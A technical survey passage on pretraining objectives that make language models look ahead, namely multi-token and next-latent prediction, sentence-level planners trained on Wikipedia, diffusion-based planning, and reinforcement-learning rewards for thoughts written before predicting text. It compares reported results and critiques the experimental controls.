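Ordinary training reached 33.1% and the Belief State Transformer 42.3%. Most calculation errors came in the final equation, where a model that could no longer reach the target number wrote a false equation that appeared to reach it. Models trained with next-latent prediction made fewer of these errors, which suggests that they chose better first steps. But their advantage over multi-token prediction nearly disappeared at eight steps, so on this task how far ahead a model predicts seems to matter more than whether it predicts tokens or internal states.

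The gains on ordinary text were small. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and tested them on eight standard benchmarks. The better version of next-latent prediction averaged 59.2%, compared with 58.8% for ordinary training, but its perplexity was slightly worse, at 10.88 against 10.52. Next-latent prediction also made it possible to generate text up to 3.3 times as fast, because the small network can draft many tokens in a row. The researchers say that larger models will probably need a more powerful network in its place.

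### What large models use, and why

Developers of large models have mostly adopted multi-token prediction, the simplest of these methods. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, October 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3 and its successor V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use it. DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, was the first to use it at that scale. It was trained to predict the next two tokens, and its developers found that this helped, according to Hu and colleagues.

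DeepSeek's version differs from Gloeckle's in that its extra module, as Teoh and colleagues describe it, combines the model's internal state with the next token, then predicts the one after. In the star puzzle, a module given 30 could still find 8 by copying. This design makes drafts more consistent, but it probably restores part of the shortcut that looking ahead was supposed to remove.

Developers add extra heads for both quality and speed, but speed now seems to be the more important reason. Teoh writes that the heads serve largely to accelerate generation. Faster generation is especially valuable in reinforcement learning, where generating the model's attempts often takes most of the time. Nemotron 3 Ultra has a separate training phase to make the heads agree with the model's own next-token predictions, which improves drafting but teaches the model nothing new about where a text is going.

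Teoh also tested the effect on quality in models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, each predicting three extra tokens. Soft-MTP is his modified version of the method.

| 1.2-billion-parameter model | Next token | Multi-token | Soft-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 |
| Average of eight benchmarks | 56.75% | 56.80% | 57.31% |
| GSM8K, after fine-tuning | 47.69% | 48.60% | 49.66% |
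| MATH-500, after fine-tuning | 24.80% | 23.20% | 25.00% |
| HumanEval, 64 attempts, after fine-tuning | 39.02% | 40.85% | 43.90% |

The modification comes from splitting the training signal in two. Let $p$ be a far-ahead head's prediction for some token, $q$ the model's ordinary prediction for the same token once it has read everything before it, and $x$ the actual token. The error that drives training is then

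$$p - x = (p - q) + (q - x)$$

Suppose the far-ahead head gives the correct word a probability of 10%, and the ordinary head, a few tokens later, gives it 40%. The far-ahead head falls 90 points short of certainty. Of these, 30 points come from lacking information that the model gains over those few tokens, and the other 60 come from what it still cannot predict by then. Teoh found that this second part makes up about 80% of the signal that reaches the trunk and is much noisier than the first. Soft-MTP removes the second part from the training signal for the trunk and the extra heads, and the models improved.

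This result is a problem for the choice-point argument. If the benefit came from extra weight on hard tokens, removing the part of the training signal that comes from the model's own difficulty with them should have hurt performance, but it did not. In these models, the useful part of the signal trained earlier positions to anticipate what the model would soon predict anyway.

### Better prediction or planning?

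The scores may be higher because a model learns more from each training text when it has to predict more from it, which is a simpler explanation than planning. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) interprets these methods as ways to get more out of the same data. Several of Gloeckle and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The advantage on MBPP shrank from 3.8 points to 2.4 when the models trained on more text, and on GSM8K it reversed. Two-token training made small models much better at repeating a name from earlier in a story, but the benefit vanished in larger models, which learned to do so without it. Faster early learning would produce this pattern, whereas the benefit of a new ability to plan should have lasted.

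Models trained only to predict the next token often have some information about later tokens too. *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (Goel, Gagrani and colleagues, 2026) got useful drafts of several tokens from such models without changing their weights. Much of what an extra head learns may therefore be how to read out information that the trunk already has.

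The star graphs and Countdown are better evidence because the right first step depends on the goal. A network that solves a new star graph without writing anything first has computed how that step leads to the goal, whether or not it compared the other arms. But these networks were small, and each was trained on one kind of puzzle. The largest models in these controlled comparisons on ordinary text are the 8-billion-parameter models of Mahajan and colleagues, and their benchmark scores depend on knowledge and accurate execution as well as foresight.

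The experiments on couplets suggest a more direct test. Researchers could train two models of the same size on the same text, giving only one an extra objective to predict further ahead, and then suppress the planned rhyme at the line break in both. If the objective teaches planning, suppressing the rhyme should change the ending, and the words that lead up to it, more often in the model trained with that objective. Teoh and colleagues say they have not yet studied how their method shapes a model's internal representations.

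## A planner trained on unlabeled Wikipedia text

Training a model to predict further ahead changes what it learns from a text, but the model still writes without an explicit plan. Cornille and colleagues at KU Leuven added one by training a second network, a planner module, to predict what kind of sentence comes next. They trained a language model to use that prediction while writing the sentence. Both networks learned from unlabeled Wikipedia articles.

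### Turning sentences into writing actions

One of the articles is about Weeks, a lawyer and politician in Massachusetts. After mentioning his 1922 run for the Senate, the article adds, "He finished sixth with less than 1% of the vote." After mentioning his 1941 run for mayor, it adds, "He finished last in a four candidate primary." Both sentences serve the same function in the article, which is to report how he placed, and the planner has to predict that function rather than the exact words.

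To find such jobs without labels, the researchers split the articles into sentences. A ready-made text encoder called MPNet turned each sentence into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings. A standard algorithm called k-means then grouped the embeddings into 1,024 clusters. It places a center for each cluster among the embeddings, assigns each sentence to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its sentences' embeddings, and repeats these last two steps.

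A writing action is the number of a cluster of sentences. The clusters have no names, but a person can often guess what the sentences in one have in common. For example, if both of Weeks's results fell into cluster 212, someone who read that cluster might call it "election result". Using the whole embedding as the action would preserve more information about the sentence, but it would give the planner far too many possibilities to choose from.

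Of the ten largest clusters, one contains sentences about where people were born, another about their education, and another about their careers. Wikipedia biographies tend to cover these subjects in a certain order, which a planner can learn. Two of the clusters fit the idea less well. One is about Italian people and places, which is a topic rather than a sentence's function in the article. The other contains fragments such as "Soc." and "2nd ed.", presumably because the software mistook the period after an abbreviation for the end of a sentence.

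### Predicting an action and writing from it

The planner receives the embeddings of the earlier sentences, marked with their positions. A small transformer combines them and assigns a probability to each of the 1,024 actions. Training raises the probability of the action that came next, so the task is next-token prediction with kinds of sentences in place of tokens. After "In 1941, Weeks again ran for Mayor of Everett", a good planner would assign a high probability to cluster 212.

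The language model receives the most probable action through an adapter, a small set of added weights. The adapter looks up a vector for the action and adds it to the activations in the model's last layers at each position where the model predicts a token of the new sentence. Action 212 can therefore make "finished", "won" and "lost" more likely from the start of the sentence, but it does not indicate whether Weeks won.

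Let sentence $t_j$ have the action $a_j$ and the tokens $x_1^j, x_2^j, \ldots, x_{n_j}^j$. The probability of an article with $m$ sentences is then

$$\prod_{j=1}^{m} \prod_{i=1}^{n_j} p(x_i^j \mid a_1 t_1 \ldots a_{j-1} t_{j-1}\, a_j\, x_1^j \ldots x_{i-1}^j)$$

The factor for "finished" in the 1941 result is the probability of that word given the earlier sentences and their actions, action 212, and the word "He". Like the standard equation, this one has one factor per token, but each factor also depends on an action that describes the whole sentence. When the model generates text, it uses the planner's predicted actions instead of true ones, because a sentence has no true action until it is written.

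### How much the predictions helped

Cornille and colleagues trained on 285,310 articles, about 300 million tokens, and kept 1,000 others for testing. They used GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters, and OLMo 1B, a newer open model with about a billion.

Any model gets better at predicting Wikipedia after training on it, with or without a planner. So the researchers also trained a control model on the same articles with the same adapter, but gave it a fixed, uninformative action. The table shows perplexity, where lower is better.

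| Action given to the language model | GPT-2 small | OLMo 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no training on Wikipedia | 32.89 | 13.08 |
| Always the same action | 26.69 | 11.81 |
| The planner's prediction | 25.55 | 11.46 |
| The true action | 23.92 | 10.99 |

Most of GPT-2's improvement came from training on Wikipedia. The planner lowered perplexity by a further 1.14 points, or 4.3%. Giving the model the true action would have lowered it by 2.77 points, so the planner achieved about 41% of the possible reduction. For OLMo, it achieved about 43%, but lowered perplexity by only 3.0%. The researchers expect smaller effects in larger models, which already predict text better.

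No planner can match the result in the last row, because the true action reveals information about the sentence the model is trying to predict. The planner chose the true action 24.7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for a random guess. On average, it ranked the true action 36th out of 1,024.

Making the planner more accurate helped surprisingly little. A simpler planner that compressed the whole context into one vector was right 21.9% of the time, yet perplexity rose only from 25.55 to 25.59. The starting values of the adapter's vectors mattered much more. When the researchers used random numbers instead of the cluster centers, perplexity was 27.29, worse than with the uninformative action. Perplexity improved as the number of clusters increased to 8,192, because smaller clusters give more information about a sentence. Beyond that it got worse, because the right cluster became harder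 to predict.

The true action was often not the most useful one. Cornille and colleagues tried every action for each sentence in 58 articles and found that the true one did only about as well as the 18th best. With so many candidates, some will beat the true action by luck. To check this, they added random noise to the true action's vector, and about half of the noisy versions beat the original. But even the best noisy version helped much less than the best alternative action, so luck does not fully explain the result.

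Even with the control, part of the gain may come from better processing of the earlier sentences, which a larger language model could also provide. The control model had no second network to process the article. The planner has about 116 million parameters, nearly as many as GPT-2 small, and 110 million of them belong to the ready-made text encoder. This concern is weaker for OLMo, where the planner increases the model's size by only about a tenth.

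### Following the plan and predicting the text

Cornille and colleagues also trained versions of both models on the true actions and then tested them with the planner's predictions. GPT-2 trained this way had a perplexity of 26.94, slightly worse than with no useful action. But it wrote a sentence of the planned kind about 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the version trained on predicted actions.

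A language model trained on true actions learns to rely on them, because they are never wrong. Suppose the planner predicts that the next sentence will report an election result, and such predictions are right one time in four. A model trained on true actions might give that kind of sentence a probability of 90% and all other kinds 10%, while a model trained on predicted actions might give 25% and 75%. When the planner is right, the first model gives the real kind of sentence 3.6 times as much probability as the second does. When the planner is wrong, which happens three times as often, the first model gives it less than a seventh as much. Training on predicted actions lowers perplexity because the model learns to rely less on the planner.

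The 20% figure is very low, since human writers, who never saw the planner's predictions, wrote the predicted kind of sentence 24.7% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the model was continuing its own text, which may be harder to predict than a real article. Still, the model matched its plan no more often than people who never saw it, so it is hardly carrying out a plan. It seems to use the prediction as a hint about which words are likely.

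Trusting the plan did make the structure of the generated articles more like that of real ones. To measure this, the researchers converted the generated articles into sequences of writing actions and calculated how poorly a simple statistical model, trained on the sequences in real articles, predicted them. For GPT-2, this "latent perplexity" was 353 with the uninformative action, 206 after training on predicted actions and 92 after training on true ones. A model that follows a plausible but wrong plan can produce a well-ordered article, even though it scores worse at predicting a real one.

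This measure is partly circular because it is based on the same 1,024 actions that the planner learned to predict. A second measure, edit distance, counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the generated action sequence into that of the real article. The three GPT-2 versions scored 3.88, 3.78 and 3.69, differing much less than on the first measure. In OLMo, training on true actions gave a slightly worse edit distance than training on predicted ones.

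In *End-to-end Planner Training for Language Modeling*, Cornille, Mai and colleagues (2024) tried to get both benefits by mixing true and predicted actions in training. As the share of predicted actions rose, perplexity improved by up to about 5%, but the model followed its plan less often. Starting with true actions and gradually switching to predicted ones worked no better than using predicted ones throughout.

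### Planning tokens and the internal planner

A language model can also predict its own writing actions, which makes it an internal planner. Wang, Caccia and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Guiding Language Model Reasoning with Planning Tokens* for mathematics problems and questions that require several facts. They split worked solutions into steps and sorted the steps into a few types, in one version with k-means clustering. They then inserted planning tokens before each step to indicate its type, and the model learned to write these tokens before writing the step.

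The best way of sorting the steps raised the average accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters from 40.7% to 43.9%. Inserting identical tokens before every step, so that they carried no information about its type, raised accuracy to 42.2%. About half of the gain therefore came from something other than the plan, probably the extra computation that more tokens allow. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, most of the gain depended on the information about step type, while in Microsoft's smaller Phi-1.5 almost none of it did.

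Planning tokens helped most on long solutions, where a plan should matter most. But the method needs worked solutions to learn from, so it does not meet the Leuven group's aim of learning to plan from any text.

Cornille and colleagues give three reasons for preferring an external planner. An action affects a whole sentence, so it deserves more weight than a single token. Choosing an action well may require more computation than a language model uses for one token. And researchers can train a planner once and attach it to many language models.

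To compare the two designs, the researchers built a version of the internal planner for Wikipedia. They added the 1,024 actions to GPT-2's vocabulary, so the model predicted an action before each sentence. For this test, the external planner also passed its predictions to GPT-2 as tokens. Perplexity was 0.81 points lower with the external planner than with the internal one when the researchers trained all of GPT-2's weights, and 1.22 points lower when they used LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights.

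A difference in training could explain the external planner's whole advantage. The internal planner learns to predict actions and use them at the same time, so the researchers trained it on true actions. The external planner was trained beforehand, so its language model could train on predicted actions. In the main experiment, GPT-2 did 1.39 points worse when trained on true actions instead of predicted ones, a larger difference than either gap in this comparison. That figure comes from the adapter version and might differ when the actions are tokens, but it leaves little reason to think that a planner does better because it is external. The external planner also had its own text encoder, which the internal one lacked.

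### Plans of up to ten sentences

The planner looked only one sentence ahead, which Cornille and colleagues named as the first limitation to overcome. In a follow-up paper, Mai and colleagues extended it to as many as ten sentences. They added a function that predicts the planner's next internal state from its current state and a predicted action, much as MuZero predicts the effect of a move. In the Weeks article, the planner could predict a candidacy, then its result, then the next candidacy, without writing any of the sentences.

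This function is a world model in the same narrow sense as Teoh and colleagues' small network. An action in their method is a single token, while a writing action covers a whole sentence, so ten steps reach much further into the text.

For a plan of $T$ sentences after sentence $i$, the probability is

$$p(a_{i+1} \ldots a_{i+T} \mid t_1 \ldots t_i) = \prod_{j=1}^{T} p(a_{i+j} \mid a_{i+1} \ldots a_{i+j-1},\, t_1 \ldots t_i)$$

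The planner samples several plans from these probabilities. One small transformer turns each plan into a vector, and another combines the vectors into a single signal for the language model. All the results are for GPT-2 small. The original planner had a perplexity of 25.54 in this comparison.

| Sentences in each plan | 1 plan | 5 plans | 10 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | 25.56 |
| 5 | 25.88 | 25.44 | 25.35 |
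| 10 | 25.76 | 25.40 | 25.32 |

The best version improved on the original by 0.22 points, or less than 1%. Going from five sentences to ten hardly helped, which the researchers attribute to how uncertain the distant future is.

With a single plan, the new planner did worse than the old one because it samples actions according to their probabilities instead of always choosing the most probable. If three kinds of sentences have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, always choosing the first is right 40% of the time, while sampling is right only 34% of the time. Sampling several plans makes up for this because the language model can then take the planner's uncertainty into account. Perplexity was still improving at 50 plans, the most the researchers tried, but each plan added about 15 minutes to the hour or so needed to measure it, so ten plans took almost three times as long as one.

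The networks that combine the plans add 116 million parameters, but these alone don't explain the improvement. With ten plans of one sentence each, perplexity was 25.56, no better than the original, so longer plans contributed something. The size of their contribution is uncertain because Mai and colleagues ran each final experiment only once, and the differences are small enough that another run could change some of them.

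The edit distance results did not show whether the articles were better organized. There was no clear trend as plans became longer or more numerous, and a deliberately weakened version with a poor perplexity of 25.78 got the best score. Mai and colleagues call the measure noisy and advise others to reconsider it.

### Training the planner and the language model together

In both versions, the planner stopped learning before the language model began to use it. It had learned to match cluster numbers, which may not be what helps a language model most. Training the two together is difficult because the planner gives the language model a single choice. A small change in the planner's weights usually leaves that choice the same, so the language model's errors don't show how to adjust those weights.

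Cornille and colleagues got around this in the end-to-end version by passing on a blend of all the actions. If the planner gives action $a$ a probability of $p_a$, and $E_l(a)$ is the vector for that action in layer $l$, the language model receives

$$r_l = \sum_a p_a \, E_l(a)$$

The blend changes smoothly with the planner's weights, so ordinary training can adjust them. The blend also preserves information, since a planner that assigns 40% probability to an election result and 30% to a change of residence passes on both possibilities.

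The best results came from keeping the planner fixed for the first half of the language model's training and then training both together. Perplexity fell from 25.55 to 25.23 for GPT-2 and from 11.46 to 11.37 for OLMo. Training the planner from the beginning gave slightly worse results, probably because the planner lost some of what it had learned about sentence types.

For GPT-2, the blend mattered more than the joint training. With the planner fixed, the blend alone lowered perplexity to 25.32. Mai and colleagues needed ten plans of ten sentences each to reach that figure, while this planner looked only one sentence ahead. Looking further ahead might still help a planner that passes on its full forecast, but neither paper tested that combination. The blend alone did not help OLMo, which had a perplexity of 11.49 with it.

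The researchers also skipped the first stage, in which the planner learns to predict writing actions, and trained the planner only to help predict the next token. GPT-2's best perplexity was then 25.80. Predicting writing actions therefore taught the planner something useful that it did not learn from predicting tokens. This is the best evidence in the three papers for the group's central idea.

### Is a forecast of the next sentence a plan?

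The Leuven planner predicts an election result after a candidacy because Wikipedia articles usually continue that way. It has no goal for the article and does not compare what would happen if the writer chose differently. Its predictions can still be right, just as someone who has watched hundreds of cooks can guess that the gratin goes in when the chicken comes out without knowing when dinner is supposed to be ready.

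The results fit this interpretation. The language model predicted best when it received many plans or a blend of all the actions. This makes sense because a forecast should reflect every likely future, whereas a writer has to choose one outline for an article. Training the model to commit to a single action improved the order of its articles but made it worse at prediction, which was the main measure.

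A model that learns the usual order of sentences in Wikipedia still learns some of the results of planning, because the people who wrote the articles planned them. Choosing a kind of sentence before writing its first word also lets the model prepare the sentence as a whole. A model could produce well-organized biographies this way, but it would have more trouble with an article whose purpose called for an unusual order.

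The ten-sentence version comes closer to planning, because a search could use its world model to compare routes through an article. Cornille and colleagues suggest training a planner to estimate how much each action would lower perplexity, then searching for the best one. But this search would find the action that best predicts what a person wrote. To make a grant proposal more convincing, it would need a measure of how convincing the proposal is, which unlabeled text does not supply.

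The experiments do not show whether the method helps with anything besides predicting Wikipedia text. The group did not test it on question answering or other practical tasks, because models this small do poorly on them without further training. Wikipedia also suits a planner unusually well, because its biographies tend to share one outline and its descriptions of towns another. Novels and emails have fewer regular patterns for a planner to learn.

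### Other ways to represent the plan

In the later paper *Semformer*, Yin, Ding and colleagues (2024) replaced the fixed list of sentence types with a summary of the coming text that the network learned for itself. They split each training text in two and put several planning tokens at the break. A second network compressed the text after the break into a few short vectors, and the language model was trained to predict those vectors at the planning tokens. The second network is needed only in training.

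Yin and colleagues tested this internal planner on the star puzzle that next-token training fails to solve. On graphs with ten arms of 20 nodes, counting the center, GPT-2 Large got 99.6% right, compared with 10.1% after ordinary training. When the planning tokens were given nothing to predict, it got 9.7%, so the extra computation alone did not help. But the model did not learn a fully general method. After training on graphs with 20 arms of ten nodes, it solved 60.2% of graphs with 21 arms and 2.8% of graphs with 25.

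On ordinary text, the method's benefit was harder to separate from the effect of adding extra tokens. A model with 125 million parameters reached a perplexity of 37.5 on Wikipedia text after ordinary training, 35.9 with extra tokens that had nothing to predict, and 35.6 with the full method. The full method had a larger advantage on LAMBADA, a test of predicting words that depend on distant context. Perplexity there was 42.5 after ordinary training, 43.3 with the extra tokens alone, and 38.8 with the full method.

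*Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the Leuven design. Its model, STAR-LDM, also plans with sentence embeddings but does not sort them into clusters. Before continuing a prompt, the model starts with an embedding of random noise and removes the noise over about 50 steps, until the embedding describes a plausible continuation. It then writes that continuation. This way of removing noise, called diffusion, is also used in many image generators.

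STAR-LDM also learns how much to rely on a plan. In training, the model receives the true continuation's embedding with varying amounts of noise, along with the noise level. It comes to rely on the plan when there is little noise and on the prompt when there is a lot. The original Leuven models received a single action with no indication of its reliability. The later versions conveyed some of the planner's uncertainty through several plans or a blend of actions.

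Lovelace and colleagues built STAR-LDM on GPT-2 Large and trained it on about 16 billion tokens of web text. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged endings for 200 short stories on coherence and common sense, it chose STAR-LDM's over those of the larger GPT-2 XL more than 70% of the time. But the main comparisons were with existing GPT-2 and Pythia models, and none was with a GPT-2 Large trained on the same web text without planning. The Leuven group ran a control of this kind, the uninformative action, and found that training on new text can improve a model much more than a planner does.

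STAR-LDM averaged 47.6% on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 43.6% for GPT-2 Large. The researchers scored each of STAR-LDM's answers partly by how plausible its embedding was as a plan. When they used only the probability of the answer's words, STAR-LDM averaged 41.5%. The gain therefore depended on judging the meaning of a whole answer at once, with the help of another ready-made text encoder.

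STAR-LDM can also take a goal. Let $z$ be the noisy plan and $y$ a property the user wants, such as a negative tone. A small classifier estimates how likely the plan is to have that property, and each step then moves the plan in the direction

$$\nabla_z \log p(z) + s \, \nabla_z \log p(y \mid z)$$

The first term makes the plan plausible, and the second, whose strength is set by $s$, makes it more likely to have the desired property. With this method, Lovelace and colleagues made almost all continuations negative in tone while keeping them more fluent than those of a specialized method. The classifier learned from labeled examples, such as product reviews, so the goal did not come from unlabeled text. The goal also concerned the tone of a single continuation, which the model could achieve without working out a series of steps.

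## Learning to think before predicting ordinary text

The KU Leuven planner gave the language model a label for the next sentence. A model can also prepare for a prediction by first writing a short passage of reasoning, called a thought. Three groups trained models to do this on ordinary text. When a thought made the actual continuation easier to predict, training made similar thoughts more likely. The reward comes from the text itself, so nobody has to write questions or check answers.

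### Thoughts between the words

In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) built on STaR, an earlier method in which a model writes out reasoning for a set of questions and then trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. They pointed out that ordinary text also depends on unstated reasoning, such as the missing steps of a proof, and wanted a model to learn to fill it in.

In each round of training, the model writes thoughts in parallel after every token of a 256-token passage, and each thought can draw only on the text before it. Special tokens mark where a thought starts and ends. Both tokens are initialized with the embedding of a dash, because writers often use dashes for a pause. The model then predicts the next words with and without the thought, and a small added network sets the weight of each prediction. Thoughts are mostly useless early in training, and this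 weighting limits how much they worsen the predictions.

Finally, the model learns which thoughts to write. Let $c$ be the text so far, $x$ the next few tokens of the real text, and $T_j$ one of the thoughts. Its reward is

$$r_j = \log p(x \mid c, T_j) - \log \bar{p}(x \mid c)$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average probability of $x$ across all the thoughts sampled at that point.

Suppose a recipe reads "Dinner is at seven and the gratin takes 40 minutes, so put it in at" and continues with "6:20". The probabilities here are made up. In one thought, the model subtracts 40 minutes from seven, and it then gives "6:20" a probability of 40%. Two other thoughts, about the cheese and the size of the dish, leave the probability at 10%. The average is 20%, so the first thought gets a reward of log(0.40/0.20), about +0.69, and the others get −0.69. Zelikman and colleagues found training more stable when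 they ignored negative rewards, so only the first thought would be reinforced.

The experiments started from the base version of Mistral 7B, which had not been trained as a reasoning model, and used eight graphics processors. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Training text | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
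|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.9% | 36.3% |
| General web pages (C4) | 8.1% | 42.6% |
| Mathematical web pages (OpenWebMath) | 10.9% | 47.2% |

The GSM8K scores are low because the model had to answer without writing out a solution. When it could write one, and the researchers took a majority vote over eight attempts, accuracy rose from 40.6% to 47.7%. That test had only 128 problems, so the gain is nine more correct answers.

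Longer thoughts produced larger gains, though in several runs the scores eventually fell. The extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. In an earlier study that Zelikman and colleagues cite, fine-tuning a different model to use a single "pause" token raised its CommonsenseQA score by only two points and hurt its GSM8K score.

### Rewarding a correct guess

A year later, *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong et al., 2025) replaced the change in probability with a simpler reward. The model reasons about a text, then guesses how it continues. The reward is 1 if the guess exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends where a token ends, and 0 otherwise. In the recipe, "6:20" would earn 1 and "twenty past six" would earn 0, although they mean the same time.

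The researchers present this as a way to use reinforcement learning on any text, but their experiment was much narrower. The training text was 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. They used a small model to find the tokens that were hard to predict and trained only on those. The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had already learned to reason. It learned from about two million responses over 1,000 training steps, each with 256 positions and eight responses per position.

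On the hardest tokens of unseen solutions, the trained model predicted correctly 23.8% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the original model predicting directly. When the original model reasoned first, it was right only 1.4% of the time. Much of the training therefore went into teaching a model that could already solve problems the unfamiliar task of reasoning before predicting a token. The gain over direct prediction was three to four percentage points at every level of difficulty.

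The training also helped with ordinary questions. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, and from 51.2% to 56.3% on a set of questions with checkable answers. After further reinforcement learning on such questions, the model reached 58.3%, while the original model reached 52.7% with the same reinforcement learning.

However, the control is weak. Dong and colleagues trained another copy on the same solutions by ordinary next-token prediction, and its score on the checkable questions fell to 10.7%. That copy probably stopped reasoning before answering, so almost any method that preserved this reasoning would have beaten it. Dong and colleagues could have made a more informative comparison by training the starting model with rewards for solving the same 4,428 problems, but they do not report one.

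### Rewarding information gain

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, returned to probabilities. Their method, developed mainly at Nvidia, compares the prediction made after a thought with one made without any thought:

$$r_j = \log p(x \mid c, T_j) - \log p_0(x \mid c)$$

Here $x$ is a single token, and $p_0$ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model, which predicts without thinking first. If "6:20" were one token and the copy gave it a probability of 16%, the useful thought in the example would score about +0.92 and each of the others about −0.47.

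The comparison with not thinking matters less than the researchers suggest. Before updating the model, the algorithm subtracts the average reward of all the thoughts at that position from each thought's reward. Since $p_0$ is the same for every thought, it cancels out. If the copy had given "6:20" a probability of 30%, the three rewards would change but the update would be the same. By the published formulas, RLP reinforces thoughts that do better than other thoughts, even where not thinking would do better. Its reward is therefore very similar to Quiet-STaR's.

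RLP differs more in scale. At each training position the model writes 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens, whereas the Quiet-STaR experiments used thoughts of about a dozen tokens. To limit computation, Hatamizadeh and colleagues rewarded only one randomly chosen token per document. The documents were web pages, academic papers and mathematics textbooks.

The table shows average scores on mathematics and science benchmarks. The comparison models received more next-token training instead of RLP. Post-training consisted of fine-tuning on worked solutions and then reinforcement learning on 7,500 mathematics problems with checkable answers.

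| Model and stage | Next-token training | RLP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, before post-training | 30.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, after post-training | 39.9% | 42.5% |
| Nemotron Nano 12B, before post-training | 42.8% | 61.3% |
| Nemotron Nano 12B, after post-training | 65.3% | 68.1% |

The researchers say that the gains compound with post-training, but post-training cut RLP's lead by half for the smaller model and from 18.5 points to 2.8 for the larger one. Post-training alone would therefore have given the larger model most of the gain from RLP. The early gains were also uneven, and the larger model's score on one set of competition problems fell from 70.6% to 57.2% before post-training raised it again.

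A large part of the early gain probably came from learning to write out reasoning and give a usable answer. The 12-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, rose from 54% to 79% after RLP on 250 million tokens of text. So little text could hardly have taught it that much about law or medicine. In another experiment, a much earlier version of the same model scored 12% on MMLU before RLP and 13% after. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so that version must often have failed to give a valid answer.

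RLP kept its advantage when next-token training used roughly the same amount of computation. In a separate test with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, RLP on 170 million tokens of a reasoning dataset raised the average score from 34.2% to 43.4%, while next-token training on 6 billion tokens reached 38.0%. RLP on ordinary web pages reached 42.1%, so the method did not depend on text written to teach reasoning.

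Hatamizadeh and colleagues also ran their own version of Reinforcement Pre-Training from the same small model. With equal computation, it averaged 35.7%, compared with 42.9% for RLP. When both methods trained on the competition problems, the gap was less than two points.

Unlike the Microsoft group, they started from models that had not gone through post-training. But such models may already have seen a lot of reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a late stage of pretraining that emphasizes mathematics, science and code to prepare models for reinforcement learning. According to the guide, Qwen's version of this stage is rich in reasoning, and a reinforcement learning recipe that worked well on Qwen failed entirely on Meta's Llama, which lacked such a stage. The success of RLP on Qwen therefore doesn't show that rewards from ordinary text can teach reasoning to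 a model that hasn't already seen much of it.

### Rewards from text and from checkable answers

Today's reasoning models, which solve long formal planning problems, learned mostly from problems with checkable answers. Their training rewards any line of reasoning that reaches the right answer, however unusual. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) calls this kind of reward outcome-based.

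A reward from text depends on what one author happened to write. If a travel guide recommends the ferry, a thought that leads the model to expect the train earns less reward, even if the train is the better choice. The reward can even favor bad plans. Suppose a careless recipe writer puts the gratin in at 5:00 for a 7:00 dinner. A thought that leads the model to expect this mistake would earn more reward than one that leads it to the right time.

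The advantage of ordinary text is its abundance. The 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model trained on 20 trillion tokens, while its post-training used 7,500 checkable problems. But so far, computation has limited these methods more than the supply of data has. The Microsoft group trained on at most about 256,000 token positions, about 4% of the 6 million tokens in one batch of Hatamizadeh and colleagues' next-token training.

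Reinforcement learning on checkable answers also works earlier in training than many developers assumed. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it to a 1-billion-parameter model trained on only 4 billion tokens and raised its GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to about 18%. Some runs at this stage failed to improve, depending on the random starting conditions, but the result still weakens the case for using text rewards only to prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

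Ordinary pretraining also prepares a model for reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared versions of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. The better a version predicted text, the better it performed after reinforcement learning. A method such as RLP therefore has to help more than better prediction alone would. The best available estimate of how much more it helps is its lead after post-training, which was just under three points in both models.

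Text rewards should be most valuable for writing that has no automatic grader, but the three groups tested their models mainly on mathematics, science and multiple-choice questions, which already have checkable answers. None reported results on a planning benchmark or evaluated the organization of long documents.

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model at Meta to write the next 128 tokens of a document, and had a stronger model judge the result. In a further stage, they added written reasoning to the training text and used a judge to reward useful thoughts. A good continuation can earn a reward even if it differs from the author's, but the reward no longer comes from the text alone. The judge has already gone through post-training, so the new model partly learns what the judge learned there. *From P(y|x) to P(y)*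 (2026) describes its method as reinforcement learning in "pre-train space", but it trains on reasoning tasks with checkable answers.

Research on training models to think before predicting ordinary text was still at an early stage in 2026. *The Latent Space*, a survey published that April, calls the use of reinforcement signals during pretraining a "nascent thread". One method it describes, LoopRPT, rewards reasoning in a model's internal activations instead of in written thoughts. The largest model in the RLP and Reinforcement Pre-Training experiments had 14 billion parameters.

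### The cost of a thought

Generating thoughts takes a lot of computation. To produce a reward for one token of text, RLP can generate 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, or up to 32,768 tokens in total. Reinforcement Pre-Training can generate up to twice as many, with eight responses of up to 8,192 tokens each. Next-token training generates no tokens and gets a signal from every token it reads. With RLP's settings, rewarding every token in a trillion-token collection could require more than 30,000 trillion generated tokens.

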